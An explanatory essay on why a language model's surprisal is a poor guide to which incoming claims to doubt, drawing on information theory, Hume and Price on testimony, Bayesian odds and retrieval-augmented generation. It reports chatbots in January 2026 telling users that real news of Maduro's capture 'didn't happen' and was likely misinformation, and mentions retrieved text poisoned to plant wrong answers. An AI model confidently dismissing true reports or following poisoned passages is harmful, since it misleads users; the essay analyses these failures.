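# Why a language model's surprise is a poor guide to whether incoming information should be doubted

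## Surprisal, perplexity, novelty and suspicion

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Surprisal is calculated from those probabilities and rises as the text becomes less probable. Text is improbable but trustworthy, or probable but untrustworthy, more often than one might expect, so surprisal is a poor guide to which incoming information to distrust. It is appealing for this purpose because a model needs little computation to find the surprisal of any message, web page or document it receives.

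On 3 January 2026 US forces raided Caracas before dawn, captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, and flew him to New York. Hours later the magazine Wired asked several AI chatbots about the raid. According to the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*, Claude and Google's system coped with the question, while ChatGPT and Perplexity did not. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), from the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University, gives a fuller account. ChatGPT's answer was "That didn't happen", followed by a claim that Maduro was still free. Perplexity's answer was that the premise had no support in credible reporting and that any such claims "likely originate from misinformation or hypothetical scenarios". Both answers were wrong, and both implied that someone had misled the user.

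Wired called the outputs "expected behavior", since a model has no training data from after its knowledge cutoff, which was September 2024 for the version of ChatGPT in the test. The Tow Center disagreed. On 5 January its staff put the same question to ChatGPT, which searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the Tow Center blames the automatic routing that decides whether a question needs a search. Marcus saw the problem disappear within a couple of hours and supposes that OpenAI patched it. On either account, the answer changed without newer training data.

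Perplexity spokesperson Jesse Dwyer told Wired that the system had flagged the question as "likely fraud". CJR takes this to mean that something in the wording or context led the system to use less computing on the question, and that the answer may then have relied on stale data. If that is right, the flag reduced the effort given to the question that most needed a search, when it should have increased it.

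In this case, a true but unlikely claim was dismissed, much as Google's Gemini 3 had earlier rejected a correct statement of the date. A surprisal test could make the same mistake. The case does not show that surprisal was to blame, though, because nobody measured the surprisal of Wired's question and companies do not disclose how their routing works.

Chatbots get recent news through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). When a user asks a question, a search program finds passages and the system adds them to the model's input before the model answers. Retrieving the right page helps only if the model uses it in its answer. A page can also be wrong, or it can be poisoned data that an attacker planted to change the answer. The system therefore needs a way to decide whether to trust the retrieved passages as well as the user's claim.

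### From probabilities to perplexity

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and these probabilities add up to 1. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give the example "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully", where the next word is likely to be "blue", "green" or "clear" and unlikely to be "refrigerator". The model learns these probabilities in training, when a program adjusts it to give more probability to the tokens that actually come next in a very large body of text.

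Multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens gives the probability of the whole text. These products soon become tiny, and it is easier to work with logarithms. The surprisal of a token is

surprisal(token) = −log₂ P(token | preceding text)

and its unit is the bit. A token to which the model gave probability 1 has a surprisal of 0, and every halving of the probability adds one bit. Linguists use the same formula for words. Zarcone, van Schijndel and colleagues (2016), in *Salience and Attention in Surprisal-Based Accounts of Language Processing*, review experiments in which surprisal correlated with reading time, and with the size of an electrical response in the brain called the N400. So the measure has a good record as a predictor of the effort of reading. It has no such standing as a measure of relevance, which Zarcone and colleagues say outright that it does not quantify.

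Take a text of four tokens to which a model gave, in order, the probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. The surprisals are 1, 2, 3 and 2 bits, or 8 bits for the text. (As a check, the product of the four probabilities is 1/256, and −log₂ of 1/256 is 8.) The average is 2 bits per token. Perplexity is two raised to that average:

perplexity = 2^(total surprisal ÷ number of tokens) = 2^(8/4) = 4

A perplexity of 4 means the model predicted the text about as well as if it had to guess among four equally likely tokens at every step. A high perplexity means it predicted the text badly.

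Perplexity is based on average surprisal per token because total surprisal grows with length, so a long, dull report will usually have a higher total than a short, absurd one. But one wrong word can make a whole report false while barely changing the average. Suppose a hundred-token text averages 2 bits per token, and someone changes a one-token name or date, raising that token's surprisal from 2 bits to 12 without affecting the others. The total rises from 200 bits to 210, and the perplexity from 4 to about 4.3.

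Both numbers also apply to a wording rather than to the claim it makes, and the two are easy to confuse. A crisp sentence about Maduro's capture and a clumsy translation of it make the same claim but get different scores. The score also depends on what comes before, so the same sentence scores lower after three paragraphs about a raid on Caracas than at the start of a conversation. It depends on the model too, since a model trained on different data will give different probabilities. No step in the calculation compares the text with the facts.

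### Novelty and changes of belief

People often use "novel" and "surprising" interchangeably, and Barto, Mirolli and Baldassarre (2013) complain in *Novelty or Surprise?* that researchers do too. On their account, surprise requires a failed prediction, whereas detecting novelty requires checking memory for anything like the present item. They write, "Something can be unanticipated without being un-experienced." "Refrigerator" after "so beautifully" would be an example, since every reader has met the word before but nobody expects it there.

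The usual way to measure a text's novelty is to turn each document into a list of numbers and compute how far the new document lies from the old ones. One common method groups the old documents into clusters and counts a new one as novel when it lies too far from the centre of every cluster. Novelty measured this way can be high when surprisal is low, as when an article covers a subject new to the collection in plain, predictable sentences. It can also be low when surprisal is high, since a garbled copy of a familiar article may stay close to the original in subject but be very hard to predict token by token.

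Some statisticians define novelty as low estimated probability, which would make it the same as high surprisal. Barto and colleagues think this definition is too narrow. It assumes that the system could list every possible observation in advance and give each a probability, but people also call an observation "novel" when they had no category for it.

A further quantity is Bayesian surprise, which measures how much a message changes what its receiver believes. Itti and Baldi, in *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention*, start with an observer who holds several hypotheses about the world, each with some probability. New data arrive, and the observer updates those probabilities by Bayes' theorem. Bayesian surprise is the distance between the beliefs after the data and the beliefs before:

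Bayesian surprise = Σ P(hypothesis | data) × log₂ [ P(hypothesis | data) ÷ P(hypothesis) ]

with the sum running over all the hypotheses. If the data leave the beliefs as they were, it is zero.

Bayesian surprise can differ greatly from surprisal. Suppose an observer thinks hypotheses A and B are equally likely, and then sees something that had a probability of 1/1024 under either one. Its surprisal is 10 bits, but the observer still thinks A and B are equally likely, so the Bayesian surprise is zero. Now suppose the observer instead sees something that had a probability of 1/2 under A and could not happen under B. Its overall probability was 1/4, so its surprisal is only 2 bits, but the observer is now certain of A, so the Bayesian surprise is 1 bit.

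Itti and Baldi use the case of data improbable under both hypotheses to warn about outlier detectors, programs that flag whatever has a low probability under the best current model. Such a program would flag the observation even though it is useless. The standard illustration is television static. In Zarcone and colleagues' account, the first frame of static is surprising on any measure and changes a belief, because it reveals that the set has a fault. After that, the viewer has nothing more to learn from the static, but surprisal stays high for as long as the set is on because nobody can predict the next pattern of dots.

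If a message consists of random letters, with each of the 26 equally likely, even the best possible predictor will have a surprisal of log₂ 26, or about 4.7 bits, per letter, however long the message is. A reader may conclude from the first line that the sender's keyboard or software is broken. The remaining lines add hundreds of bits of surprisal without changing the reader's beliefs about the world.

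In one sense, surprisal does measure a change of belief, but the belief is about which utterance is under way. Zarcone and colleagues cite the linguist Roger Levy's result that a word's surprisal equals the distance between the probability distributions over whole utterances before and after the word. That distance can be large even when the reader learns nothing about the subject of the utterance.

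Itti and Baldi also tested which quantity better predicts where people look. They tracked the eyes of eight people watching more than 25 minutes of video clips and found that 72% of gaze shifts landed on places with more Bayesian surprise than average. Bayesian surprise predicted gaze nearly 20% better than the next best measure, which looked for outliers. These results suggest that change of belief predicts what catches people's attention better than raw improbability does. But the test concerned features such as colour and motion in small patches of a screen, so it cannot establish how people judge claims.

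*A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner, 2022) lists 18 mathematical definitions of surprise and sorts them into four categories by what they measure: a mismatch between prediction and observation, the probability that the environment has changed, surprise corrected for confidence, or the size of a belief update. Surprisal is in the first category and Bayesian surprise is in the last. None of the four categories measures the probability that an observation is false.

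### Suspicion and vigilance

Suspicion is a raised probability that a message is wrong or meant to mislead, high enough to justify withholding belief or checking. The message may be an honest error or a deception. An honest error is a false message that someone sends in good faith, such as the time of day read from a stopped clock. A deception is a message that someone sends to mislead, and it need not be false. For example, a seller deceives a buyer by truthfully reporting that a car passed its inspection without mentioning that it crashed a week later.

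In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) use the title phrase for the mental mechanisms by which people guard against misinformation from others, whether accidental or intentional. They regard intentional misinformation as the greater problem. Other people are mistaken about as often as we are, they reason, so blindly trusting others' competence would work fairly well, but blindly trusting their honesty would not, because the interests of speakers and listeners rarely match exactly.

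Vigilance in this sense is compatible with a good deal of trust. Sperber and colleagues call it the opposite of *blind* trust and compare it to walking down a crowded street. Pedestrians can trust each other not to collide because they all pay some attention to where others are going. They do this mostly unconsciously, and pay closer attention when somebody nearby behaves oddly.

One half of vigilance concerns the source. A reliable informant must be competent, meaning she has genuine information, and benevolent, meaning she intends to share it with this audience. Both can vary with topic and circumstance. Sperber and colleagues give the example of Joan, whom one can generally trust on Japanese prints, "but less so when she is selling one herself", because selling changes her interests but not her competence.

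The other half concerns the content. A few contents are believable whoever utters them (logical proofs, for instance), and a few are unbelievable whoever utters them, such as the spoken sentence "I am mute". Everything else has to face the listener's existing beliefs, and those may themselves be wrong. Sperber and colleagues work through what can happen when a new claim contradicts an old belief:

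- The source is unreliable, and the listener rejects the claim. A drunk in the street announces a white elephant around the corner.
- The source has authority and the listener holds the old belief weakly, so the listener corrects the belief. Gil looks to be in his early twenties, but he tells you that he is 29.
- The listener is confident of both the source and the old belief. One of them has to give way, and it is not immediately clear which.

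In all of these cases the incoming claim clashes with expectation, but the right response differs, depending on who is speaking and how good the listener's own grounds are. Surprisal measures only the clash, which is not enough to distinguish the drunk from Gil. When the chatbots rejected the news about Maduro, which clashed with their old training data, they treated it as if it had come from the drunk.

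Hugo Mercier, who co-wrote *Epistemic Vigilance*, later developed the idea into a theory of "open vigilance". As *Are People Easily Duped by Disinformation?* (Ding and Ge, 2023) summarises it, people are at first inclined to reject what conflicts with their beliefs, and then look for cues that would justify accepting it. They need this openness because the world changes, and someone who rejected every unwelcome message could not keep up. A rule of distrusting high-surprisal text resembles the initial reaction without the search for cues.

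Thinking more about a claim doesn't solve the problem by itself either. Ding and Ge had 370 people in China rate the credibility of four news items, two true and two false, on a scale from 1 to 6. Some participants first answered a few questions about each item, which made them process it more deeply. They gave a true story about the origin of Beijing time an average rating of 4.98, compared with 4.18 in the control group. They gave a false story about deaths from rural cooking 3.71, compared with 2.64. Their ratings were higher for both stories, and the difference was at least as large for the false one.

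### An argument for using surprisal

Someone who wants to use surprisal as a guide to suspicion can still make a respectable case. It goes like this:

1. The model's probabilities reflect what is normal in honest text.
2. False or deceptive text departs from that norm.
3. Honest text seldom does.

So high surprisal is a reason for suspicion, and low surprisal is a reason for trust.

The argument has practical appeal. The model already produces the probabilities, so nobody has to collect examples of lies, find out who wrote a message or look up the facts. There are also precedents in other fields. Barto and colleagues list security and surveillance among the applications in which detecting novel or surprising observations is central. A bank that stops an odd payment reasons in roughly this way, and customers often welcome it.

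The two conclusions can fail separately. If much false text is quite ordinary, premise 2 is wrong, and low surprisal is a poor reason for trust because many falsehoods will also have low surprisal. If honest people often have improbable things to report, premise 3 is wrong. High surprisal is then a poor reason for suspicion, and a filter that rejects messages for it will discard true reports along with false ones. High surprisal is evidence against a message only if false messages have it more often than true ones do.

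Premise 1 deserves more scrutiny than it usually gets, because a model's probabilities reflect its training text, which includes novels, jokes, advertisements and mistakes as well as honest text, and which stops at a certain date. What is normal in the training text may be close to what is normal in honest text today on many topics, but on the morning of 3 January 2026 the two were not close on the question of who was governing Venezuela.

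The precedents also support less than they seem to. Barto and colleagues describe outlier detection in machine learning, where an engineer has trained a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories. The detector estimates how densely the training examples cover each region of possible inputs, and it flags any input from a thinly covered region. The engineer then distrusts the classifier's output, because its training didn't prepare it for that input. The input itself may be genuine. The argument from surprisal uses the same signal as a reason to distrust the message instead. Wired's question could have led someone to distrust either the question or the model, and in that case distrusting the model would have been right.

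## Why an improbable report can deserve belief

Lotteries are a problem for the third premise of the argument for surprisal, which was that honest text seldom departs from what is normal. In a draw with a million tickets, each ticket has a one-in-a-million chance of winning, so a newspaper's report of the winning number has a surprisal of 19.9 bits. The newspaper honestly prints such a report after every draw, and its readers are right to believe it.

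The argument also relies on the inference that a report is likely to be false if what it describes is improbable. Philosophers and mathematicians debated that inference long before anyone calculated surprisal, in a dispute about miracles that David Hume started in 1748.

### Hume's maxim

Hume argues in "Of Miracles" that people trust witnesses because they have found that reports usually match the facts. But experience also teaches them how often different kinds of events happen. When a witness reports something rare, their experience of such events counts against their trust in witnesses, and Hume concludes that the testimony loses force in proportion to how unusual the event is. He cites a Roman saying about stories that people would not believe even from Cato.

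Hume therefore adopts the maxim that testimony can establish a miracle only if its falsehood "would be more miraculous, than the fact, which it endeavours to establish". If someone tells him that they saw a dead man come back to life, he asks whether it is more probable that the person is lying or deceived than that the event happened, and he rejects the greater miracle.

Scholars disagree about what exactly Hume is comparing. In *Hume's Abject Failure*, Earman argues that the maxim is best read as a near-tautology: testimony makes a miracle credible only if, once we have heard the testimony, the miracle is more likely than not. Millican (2013), in *Earman on Hume on Miracles*, replies that Hume speaks of the testimony "considered apart and in itself". On Millican's reading, Hume compares the probability *f* that testimony of this kind is false with the probability *m* of an event of this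 kind, both taken before anyone looks at what this witness said. If *f* is the same whatever the witness reports, a true report of the event has probability *m*(1 − *f*) and a false one has probability (1 − *m*)*f*. The true report is more probable exactly when *f* is smaller than *m*, which is Hume's maxim.

Read this way, Hume's maxim is far from trivial, because it gives the right answer in a case that most people get wrong. Millican's example is a genetic condition that affects one person in a million and a test that gives the wrong answer one time in a thousand, whether or not the patient has the condition. If a billion people took the test, the result would be positive for 999 of the thousand who have the condition and for 999,999 who don't. A patient who tests positive therefore has only 1 chance in 1,002 of having the condition. Most people guess a far higher figure because they forget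 how rare the condition is, a mistake psychologists now call the base rate fallacy.

### Price's reply

Richard Price, a minister and pioneer of actuarial science, arranged for the posthumous publication of Thomas Bayes's essay on probability. In 1767 he used the essay's methods to argue against Hume, in what *The True Title of Bayes's Essay* (2013) describes as a "direct probabilistic challenge".

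Price points out that newspapers mostly print uncommon facts. Suppose a newspaper is right two times in three, and it carries nine stories about events such as a man turning 100, a death by lightning or the birth of triplets. Each of these events is rarer than a mistake in that newspaper, so a reader who followed Hume would reject all nine stories, even though six are true. The lottery is a more extreme case. The odds against any particular result are enormous, but ordinary testimony is enough to establish it.

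Price then argues that nearly all common facts are like lottery results, which is the main problem for the third premise. Before we hear that a particular person did a particular thing on a particular day, the odds against it are, in his words, "almost infinity to one". Yet honest people report such facts all the time.

Hume took the criticism well, writing to Price that the argument was "new and plausible and ingenious, and perhaps solid". He also weakened a key sentence in the 1768 edition of the essay. He had written that no testimony for a miracle "can ever possibly amount to" a probability, and he now wrote only that none "has ever amounted to" one. Earman finds the timing suggestive but thinks there is too little evidence to credit Price with the change.

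But Price went too far in claiming that improbability by itself never weakens testimony. On his view, if a witness is mistaken one time in ten, the odds are nine to one that anything he reports is true. Price imagines someone drawing a ball in the dark from a heap of a hundred black and white balls. He says the report "black" deserves the same nine-to-one odds whether the heap holds 33 black balls, 10, or only 1.

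A witness who is right 90% of the time reports the color of balls drawn from a heap of 100, of which one is black and the rest are white. In a thousand draws, about 10 balls will be black, and he will report 9 of them correctly. The other 990 will be white, and he will mistake 99 of those for black. He will say "black" 108 times and be right 9 times, so a report of black has about an 8% chance of being true. With 10 black balls in the heap the chance is 50%, and with 33 it is 82%. Here, the rarer black balls are, the less his report of one should be believed, as Hume said.

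Price had already noticed that people doubt an improbable report when the person making it might have a reason to make it even if it were false. He says people readily believe that number 1500 was the first drawn in a lottery but hesitate if they hear it was number 1, although the two are equally probable. Similarly, if some friends have bet on a number and someone announces that it was drawn, they will doubt him if he knows about the bet but believe him if he is a stranger who doesn't. The event is equally improbable in both cases, but the man who knows about the bet might name that number even if it had lost.

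### Laplace's urns

Laplace (1814), in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*, did the sums. An urn holds a thousand numbers, somebody draws one, and a witness who lies one time in ten announces that it was 79. This announcement could have come about in two ways:

- Number 79 came up and the witness told the truth. The probability is 1/1000 × 9/10, or 9/10,000.
- Another number came up (999/1000), the witness lied (1/10), and out of the 999 false numbers available he happened to choose 79 (1/999). The probability is 1/10,000.

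The odds are nine to one that 79 came up, as Price would have said. The size of the urn doesn't change these odds. In a bigger urn, 79 is less likely to come up, but a liar is also less likely to name it, and the two effects cancel.

If the witness has a stake in number 79 and so names it in one of every nine lies, the probability of a false announcement of 79 rises from 1/10,000 to 111/10,000. The probability that the announcement is true is then only 9/120, or 7.5%. Laplace also allows for the possibility that the stake makes the witness certain to tell the truth when 79 does come up, but this raises the figure only to 10/121, about 8%.

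Finally, Laplace replaces the numbers with 999 black balls and one white one, and the witness says "white". A liar who has seen a black ball can only say "white". The probability that the report is true is therefore 9/1008, less than 1%, and it would be almost zero if the urn held a million balls with only one white.

Laplace concluded that the more extraordinary the thing a witness reports, the more likely the witness is to be wrong or lying. He scolds unnamed "some authors" for thinking otherwise, and the view he describes is Price's. But if "extraordinary" just means improbable, his own example of the number 79 is a counterexample. Earman concludes, more carefully, that it depends on the case. If someone reports a man walking on a lake, and the only other thing they could have seen was an empty lake, the report is like "white". If they could have seen many other things, such as a man hanging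 from a balloon on invisible wires, it is more like "79".

Laplace also uses the urn against Pascal's argument that even a small chance of infinite happiness is worth any sacrifice. Witnesses promise some number of happy lives to those who obey, and Laplace compares them to a man with a strong motive to announce the highest number in an urn. Suppose the man lies with probability *q* and names the highest number in half of his lies. If the urn holds *N* numbers, the probability that his announcement is true is less than 1/(1 + *Nq*/2). For a promise of *N* lives, the expected number of lives is therefore always below 2/*q*. If the witness lies one time in ten, that is fewer than 20 lives, however many he promises.

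### What makes an improbable event surprising

In 1948 the mathematician Warren Weaver proposed a measure that separates the surprising from the merely improbable. As Cook (2024), in *A surprising result about surprise index*, explains it, the surprise index of outcome *i* is

S(i) = Σ p(j)² ÷ p(i)

with the sum running over all possible outcomes *j*. The numerator is the probability that an outcome has on average, so the index measures how many times less probable this outcome was than outcomes of that process usually are. In a fair lottery every ticket has an index of 1, no matter how many tickets there are. Cook's other example is the number of legs of a randomly chosen human. Two legs has an index of about 1, and any other number has a large one.

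The logarithm of Weaver's index is the surprisal of the outcome minus a fixed amount for the process that produced it. The index improves on surprisal alone because it can distinguish outcomes that have the same surprisal. Drawing "79" in a lottery with a million tickets and drawing "white" from an urn with one white ball among a million both have a surprisal of 19.9 bits, but their indices are 1 and almost a million. However, the index still doesn't take the witness into account. When Laplace's witness has a stake in number 79, the index of 79 remains 1 even though the announcement is probably false.

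In 1982, the philosopher Paul Horwich proposed that an event is surprising only if it substantially lowers the probability of the circumstances that made it seem improbable. Baras (2019), in *Why Do Certain States of Affairs Call Out for Explanation?*, introduces this idea with two dice. Ten rolls of one give 1642346124, and ten rolls of the other give 5555555555. A fair die has the same chance of producing either sequence, about one in 60 million, but only the fives make us suspicious. They lower the probability that the die is fair because a loaded die could easily have produced them, whereas nobody has a theory of the die that predicts 1642346124.

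Baras points out that this treats two conditions as one, that the event undermines what we had assumed and that some rival hypothesis would make the event highly probable. The second can hold without the first. Suppose we are 99.9% sure that the die is fair. A rival hypothesis may predict what we saw with a probability of 0.9 and still leave us 91% sure that the die is fair, because the rival was so improbable to begin with. Horwich told Baras that the first condition is his official one. It is also more useful for testimony, where there is always the rival hypothesis that the source would have said the same thing whether or not it was true. What matters is how much the report raises the probability of that hypothesis.

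*A Surprise for Horwich* (2012) objects that the definition misses important features of surprise, and proposes a different one. That may be so, but feeling surprised is separate from having a reason to suspect something other than chance. As Baras says, someone who wins a million dollars in a lottery will be very surprised and still have no such reason.

### The odds form of Bayes' rule

We can now put the witness into the calculation. Let *v* be the claim that a source reports and *y* some alternative to it. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of each after the report is its prior times the probability of the report if it is true, divided by the overall probability of the report. That last quantity is the same for *v* and *y*, so it cancels when we take the ratio:

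P(v | report) ÷ P(y | report) = [P(v) ÷ P(y)] × [P(report | v) ÷ P(report | y)]

In words, the odds after the report are the odds before it times the likelihood ratio.

If *v* is true, the source reports it with probability *r*, its reliability. (For simplicity, let *r* be the same whatever the truth is.) If *y* is true, two things have to happen before we hear "*v*". The source has to go wrong, which has probability 1 − *r*, and its error has to take the form of *v* and not some other falsehood. Call the probability of this *e*(*v* | *y*). It comes from the source's error distribution. The likelihood ratio is then *r* divided by (1 − *r*) × *e*(*v* | *y*), and in logarithms the report shifts the odds towards *v* by

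shift = log₂ [r ÷ (1 − r)] − log₂ e(v | y)

Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, use this formula as the standard for how a rational receiver should treat an answer from a tool, a document or another person. The log₂ [*r* ÷ (1 − *r*)] term depends on how often the source is right. It is 6.6 bits for a source that is right 99% of the time and zero for one that is right half the time. The log₂ *e*(*v* | *y*) term depends on how likely the source is to say *v* when it is wrong, and Kawada and Kellis call its negative the "error surprise". The error surprise is zero if the source always says *v* when it is wrong, and it adds 19.9 bits in favour of the report if the source says *v* in only one in a million errors.

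So even a poor source can provide strong evidence. Price imagines a witness who is wrong as often as right and who reports that a die landed on a particular face twice running, a result with odds of 35 to 1 against it. Price says the report has even odds of being true, which is correct if the witness's errors are spread evenly over the 35 wrong results. The witness's overall record doesn't change the odds, but when he is wrong, he has only a 1 in 35 chance of naming that particular result, which exactly balances the odds against it.

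The shift does not depend on the prior of *v*. The odds before the report already include that prior, so a receiver who marks the report down again for being improbable counts it twice. The language models that Kawada and Kellis tested made the opposite error and gave their priors too little weight. A single number for trust in a source is enough only if the source's errors are spread evenly over all the alternatives. Otherwise the receiver also needs to know what the source tends to say when it is wrong, and usually has to learn this from the source's record.

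### Three cases with a million possibilities

*Belief in Miracles and Hume's Essay* (Hambourger, 1980) argues against Hume using the example of a reliable newspaper that reports the winner of a lottery with a million entrants. The table compares three versions of this story, assuming that the source is right 99% of the time. The last column also assumes that the receiver knows how the source behaves.

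| Report | Prior | Chance that an error takes this form | Belief it deserves | Surprisal of the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Ticket 79 won"; errors fall evenly on the other tickets | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 999,999 | 0.99 | 19.9 bits |
| "Ticket 79 won"; the source says 79 whenever it errs | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 0.0001 | 6.6 bits |
| "The ball is white"; the urn holds 1 white ball and 999,999 black ones | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 0.0001 | 6.6 bits |

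When errors are spread evenly over the other tickets, the report favours ticket 79 over any one of them by 6.63 + 19.93 = 26.56 bits, or odds of about 99 million to 1. Each of the 999,999 other tickets was as probable as ticket 79 at the start, so the odds in favour of ticket 79 against all of them together are 99 to 1, which gives a belief of 0.99.

If the source says 79 whenever it errs, the error surprise is zero and the shift is only 6.63 bits, or 99 to 1 in favour of ticket 79 over each rival. Ticket 79 has 999,999 rivals, so its final odds are 99 to 999,999. The white ball has only one rival, a black ball, but the initial odds favoured black by 999,999 to 1, so the final odds are the same.

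The reports that are almost certainly false have low surprisals, which is a problem for anyone using surprisal as a guide to suspicion. The probability of hearing "ticket 79 won" has a true part, from cases where the ticket really won, and a false part, from errors. The true part is 0.99 in a million in both lottery cases. The false part is 0.01 in a million if errors fall evenly, and about one in a hundred if the source always says 79 when it errs. The belief that a report deserves is the true part as a share of the total. Surprisal depends only on the total, and a common falsehood makes the total large and the surprisal low.

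Suppose the source with the fixation on 79 says instead that ticket 80 won. Because this is not its usual mistake, the report deserves a belief of at least 0.99, even though its surprisal is 19.9 bits. A filter that accepted reports with low surprisal and rejected those with high surprisal would accept "79" and reject "80". Weaver's index would do no better if we applied it to the reports, since it is about 0.01 for "79" and about 102 for "80".

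A receiver who knows nothing about the source's habits might give every ticket number a surprisal of 19.9 bits. The filter would then treat all the reports alike, although one deserves almost no belief and the rest deserve almost complete belief.

### What survives of "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence"

Earman finds an early version of the slogan in Peter Annet, a critic of Christianity writing in the 1740s: "A history of an extraordinary uncommon kind should have more than common proof." Earman considers it a platitude that everyone in the debate accepted.

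A claim with a prior probability of one in a million does need strong evidence, with a likelihood ratio of about a million, to become more probable than not. But a careless source can provide evidence this strong. A clerk who reads out the winning number in a million-ticket lottery needs to be right only slightly more than half the time, provided that his errors are spread evenly over the other numbers. A witness who reports that the only white ball was drawn from among a million, the rest of them black, has to be wrong less than one time in a million. The prior is the same in both cases. The required reliability differs entirely because the clerk's errors are divided among 999,999 wrong numbers, while every error about a black ball produces a report of white.

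An event's prior probability should count exactly once when we weigh a report of it. Price gave it no weight when he said that a witness's word gives the same odds to whatever he reports. Hume may have counted it twice. His maxim says that even when the testimony outweighs the event's improbability, we must deduct that improbability from our confidence in the report. Earman objects that the comparison has already taken it into account.

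Hume's defenders have a good reply to much of this, though it requires changing the maxim. Millican (2024), in *Weighing Up Hume's "Of Miracles"*, describes a newspaper that reports a daily draw with four possible results. Result A is by far the most common, and B, C and D are each a hundred times rarer than the one before. The newspaper is right 97% of the time, whatever the result, and its errors are spread evenly across the other three. A report of A is then 99.99% likely to be true, a report of B 49%, a report of C about 1% and a report of D less than 0.01%. Hume was therefore right that reports of rarer events are less credible, but his maxim sets the bar too high by a factor of three, because there are three ways for a report to be false and he allowed for only one. In a lottery with a million tickets, the factor would be almost a million.

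Millican therefore proposes a revised maxim: testimony establishes a miracle only if, had the miracle not happened, such a report would be even less probable than the miracle itself. This gives the right answer for the lottery and the urn, and also for the BBC's 1967 announcement that Foinavon, a 100-to-1 outsider, had won the Grand National after a pile-up at the 23rd fence. The BBC makes mistakes far more often than a race ends like that, but it would be very unlikely to make that particular mistake.

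On this view the best part of Hume's essay is its second half, which is about why people tell miracle stories when no miracle has happened. Hume says they enjoy wonder, want to promote a holy cause, and like being first with the news. If he is right, a miracle report is like the word "white" from a witness who often says "white". Earman grants that Hume could reply this way but finds no convincing general argument for it in the essay. He notes that some witnesses may be determined to keep false miracles out of their religion, and that their error rate could be quite low.

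That is a disagreement about how reports of miracles come about, and settling it requires evidence about witnesses. The defenders may well win, but they would do so by showing that false reports of miracles are common, which the improbability of miracles cannot establish by itself. Improbability counts against a report only when error or deceit would be likely to produce the same report.

Designers of RAG systems face a similar problem when a retrieved passage contradicts the answer the model would have given without it. One method, AdaCAD, gives the passage more weight the further it moves the model's probabilities. Pham and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, tested this with a Llama model on questions for which they had planted a wrong answer in the retrieved material. The average weight was 0.375 when the model's own answer was right and 0.367 when it was wrong, a difference well within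 the margin of error. In this test, the size of the disagreement was therefore no guide to whether the model was right. Pham and Tran conclude that a system needs a prior for how often its retrieved material is correct, and separate evidence about each source.

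## How far surprisal tracks falsehood

The argument for surprisal assumes that a model's probabilities reflect what is normal in honest text, that false text departs from this norm, and that honest text rarely does. The third premise fails because honest text is often improbable. Researchers have tested the other two on pandemic rumours, encyclopedia facts, scientific abstracts and sums, none of which were written to fool a language model. In several of these tests, false claims had higher surprisal than true ones, but the difference was often modest, and some of the best results came from models that had first been given good evidence.

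### What else affects the number

One rare word can add a great deal to the surprisal of a claim. Zhang and Evans (2025), in *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact*, describe a materials science abstract that proposes a "distortions-sensitive" analysis of how liquids turn into glass. Llama-3-8B gave the token "distort", which only helps to name the method, a probability of about two in a million at that point. That is a surprisal of 19 bits, almost as much as the report of the winning ticket in a million-ticket lottery.

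Rare surnames and place names also raise surprisal. So does dialect, because a model trained mostly on standard written English gives lower probabilities to other grammar and spelling. Text in a language that is scarce in the training data usually has even higher surprisal, whether or not it is true.

Kauf, Lenci and colleagues (2024), in *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility*, add sentence length and how text is split into tokens to the list of influences. They also mention a bias in what people choose to write about. People mostly report what is new or unusual, as Price said of newspapers, and seldom mention ordinary facts, such as that a neighbour's house has a roof. This is a problem for the first premise even if every writer is honest, because what is common in honest text may be rare in the world.

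Repetition lowers surprisal. If a document makes the same claim five times, the fifth will be easier for a model to predict than the first, even though the document has offered no new evidence. Repetition of a claim across the training data has the same effect.

A probable answer can still have high surprisal if its probability is split among many phrasings. Suppose a model assigns 80% probability to answer A and 20% to answer B. If there are eight equally common ways to write A and only one way to write B, each phrasing of A has a probability of 10%, or a surprisal of 3.3 bits, while B has 20%, or 2.3 bits. If we used surprisal to decide what to doubt, we would doubt every phrasing of A more than B, even though the model gives A four times the probability.

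Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, study this effect in multiple-choice tests. One question asks what a person should use to submerge himself in water, and the only sensible option is "whirlpool bath". It gets a low probability because most of the probability for the right idea goes to "bathtub", which is not on the list. In another example, GPT-3 correctly ranks "USA" above "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but ranks "Canada" higher if "USA" is rewritten as "U.S. of A."

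Their remedy is to measure how far the question lowers an answer's surprisal:

score = surprisal(answer | neutral lead-in) − surprisal(answer | question)

The neutral lead-in is a phrase such as "the answer is:", so the corrected score no longer penalizes an answer merely for being a rare string. On OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions with four options each, a small version of GPT-3 chose the right option 17.2% of the time when Holtzman and colleagues used raw probability, below the 25% expected from guessing. With the corrected score, the same model reached 42.8%, so its raw probabilities had understated its ability to identify the right answer. The correction doesn't always help. On an easier set of science questions, it reduced the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy from 73.5% to 63.3%.

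*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) puts an upper bound on the harm from this competition. If the total probability of unlisted strings is smaller than the gap between the top two options, the competition cannot change which option ranks first. This bound is useful for multiple-choice tests, but a filter receives a single message with no list of options. To find the probability of the claim itself, the filter would have to add up the probabilities of every way of wording it.

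### Negation

Adding "not" to a sentence reverses its truth but may hardly affect how well its words fit together. Psychologists saw this effect in the N400, a brain response that tends to grow with surprisal. In *Brain Potentials Related to Stages of Sentence Verification*, Fischler, Bloom and colleagues (1983) showed people short sentences piece by piece, such as "A sparrow / is not / a vehicle", and asked whether each was true. Among sentences without "not", the false ones produced a larger N400, as we would expect if surprisal tracked falsehood.

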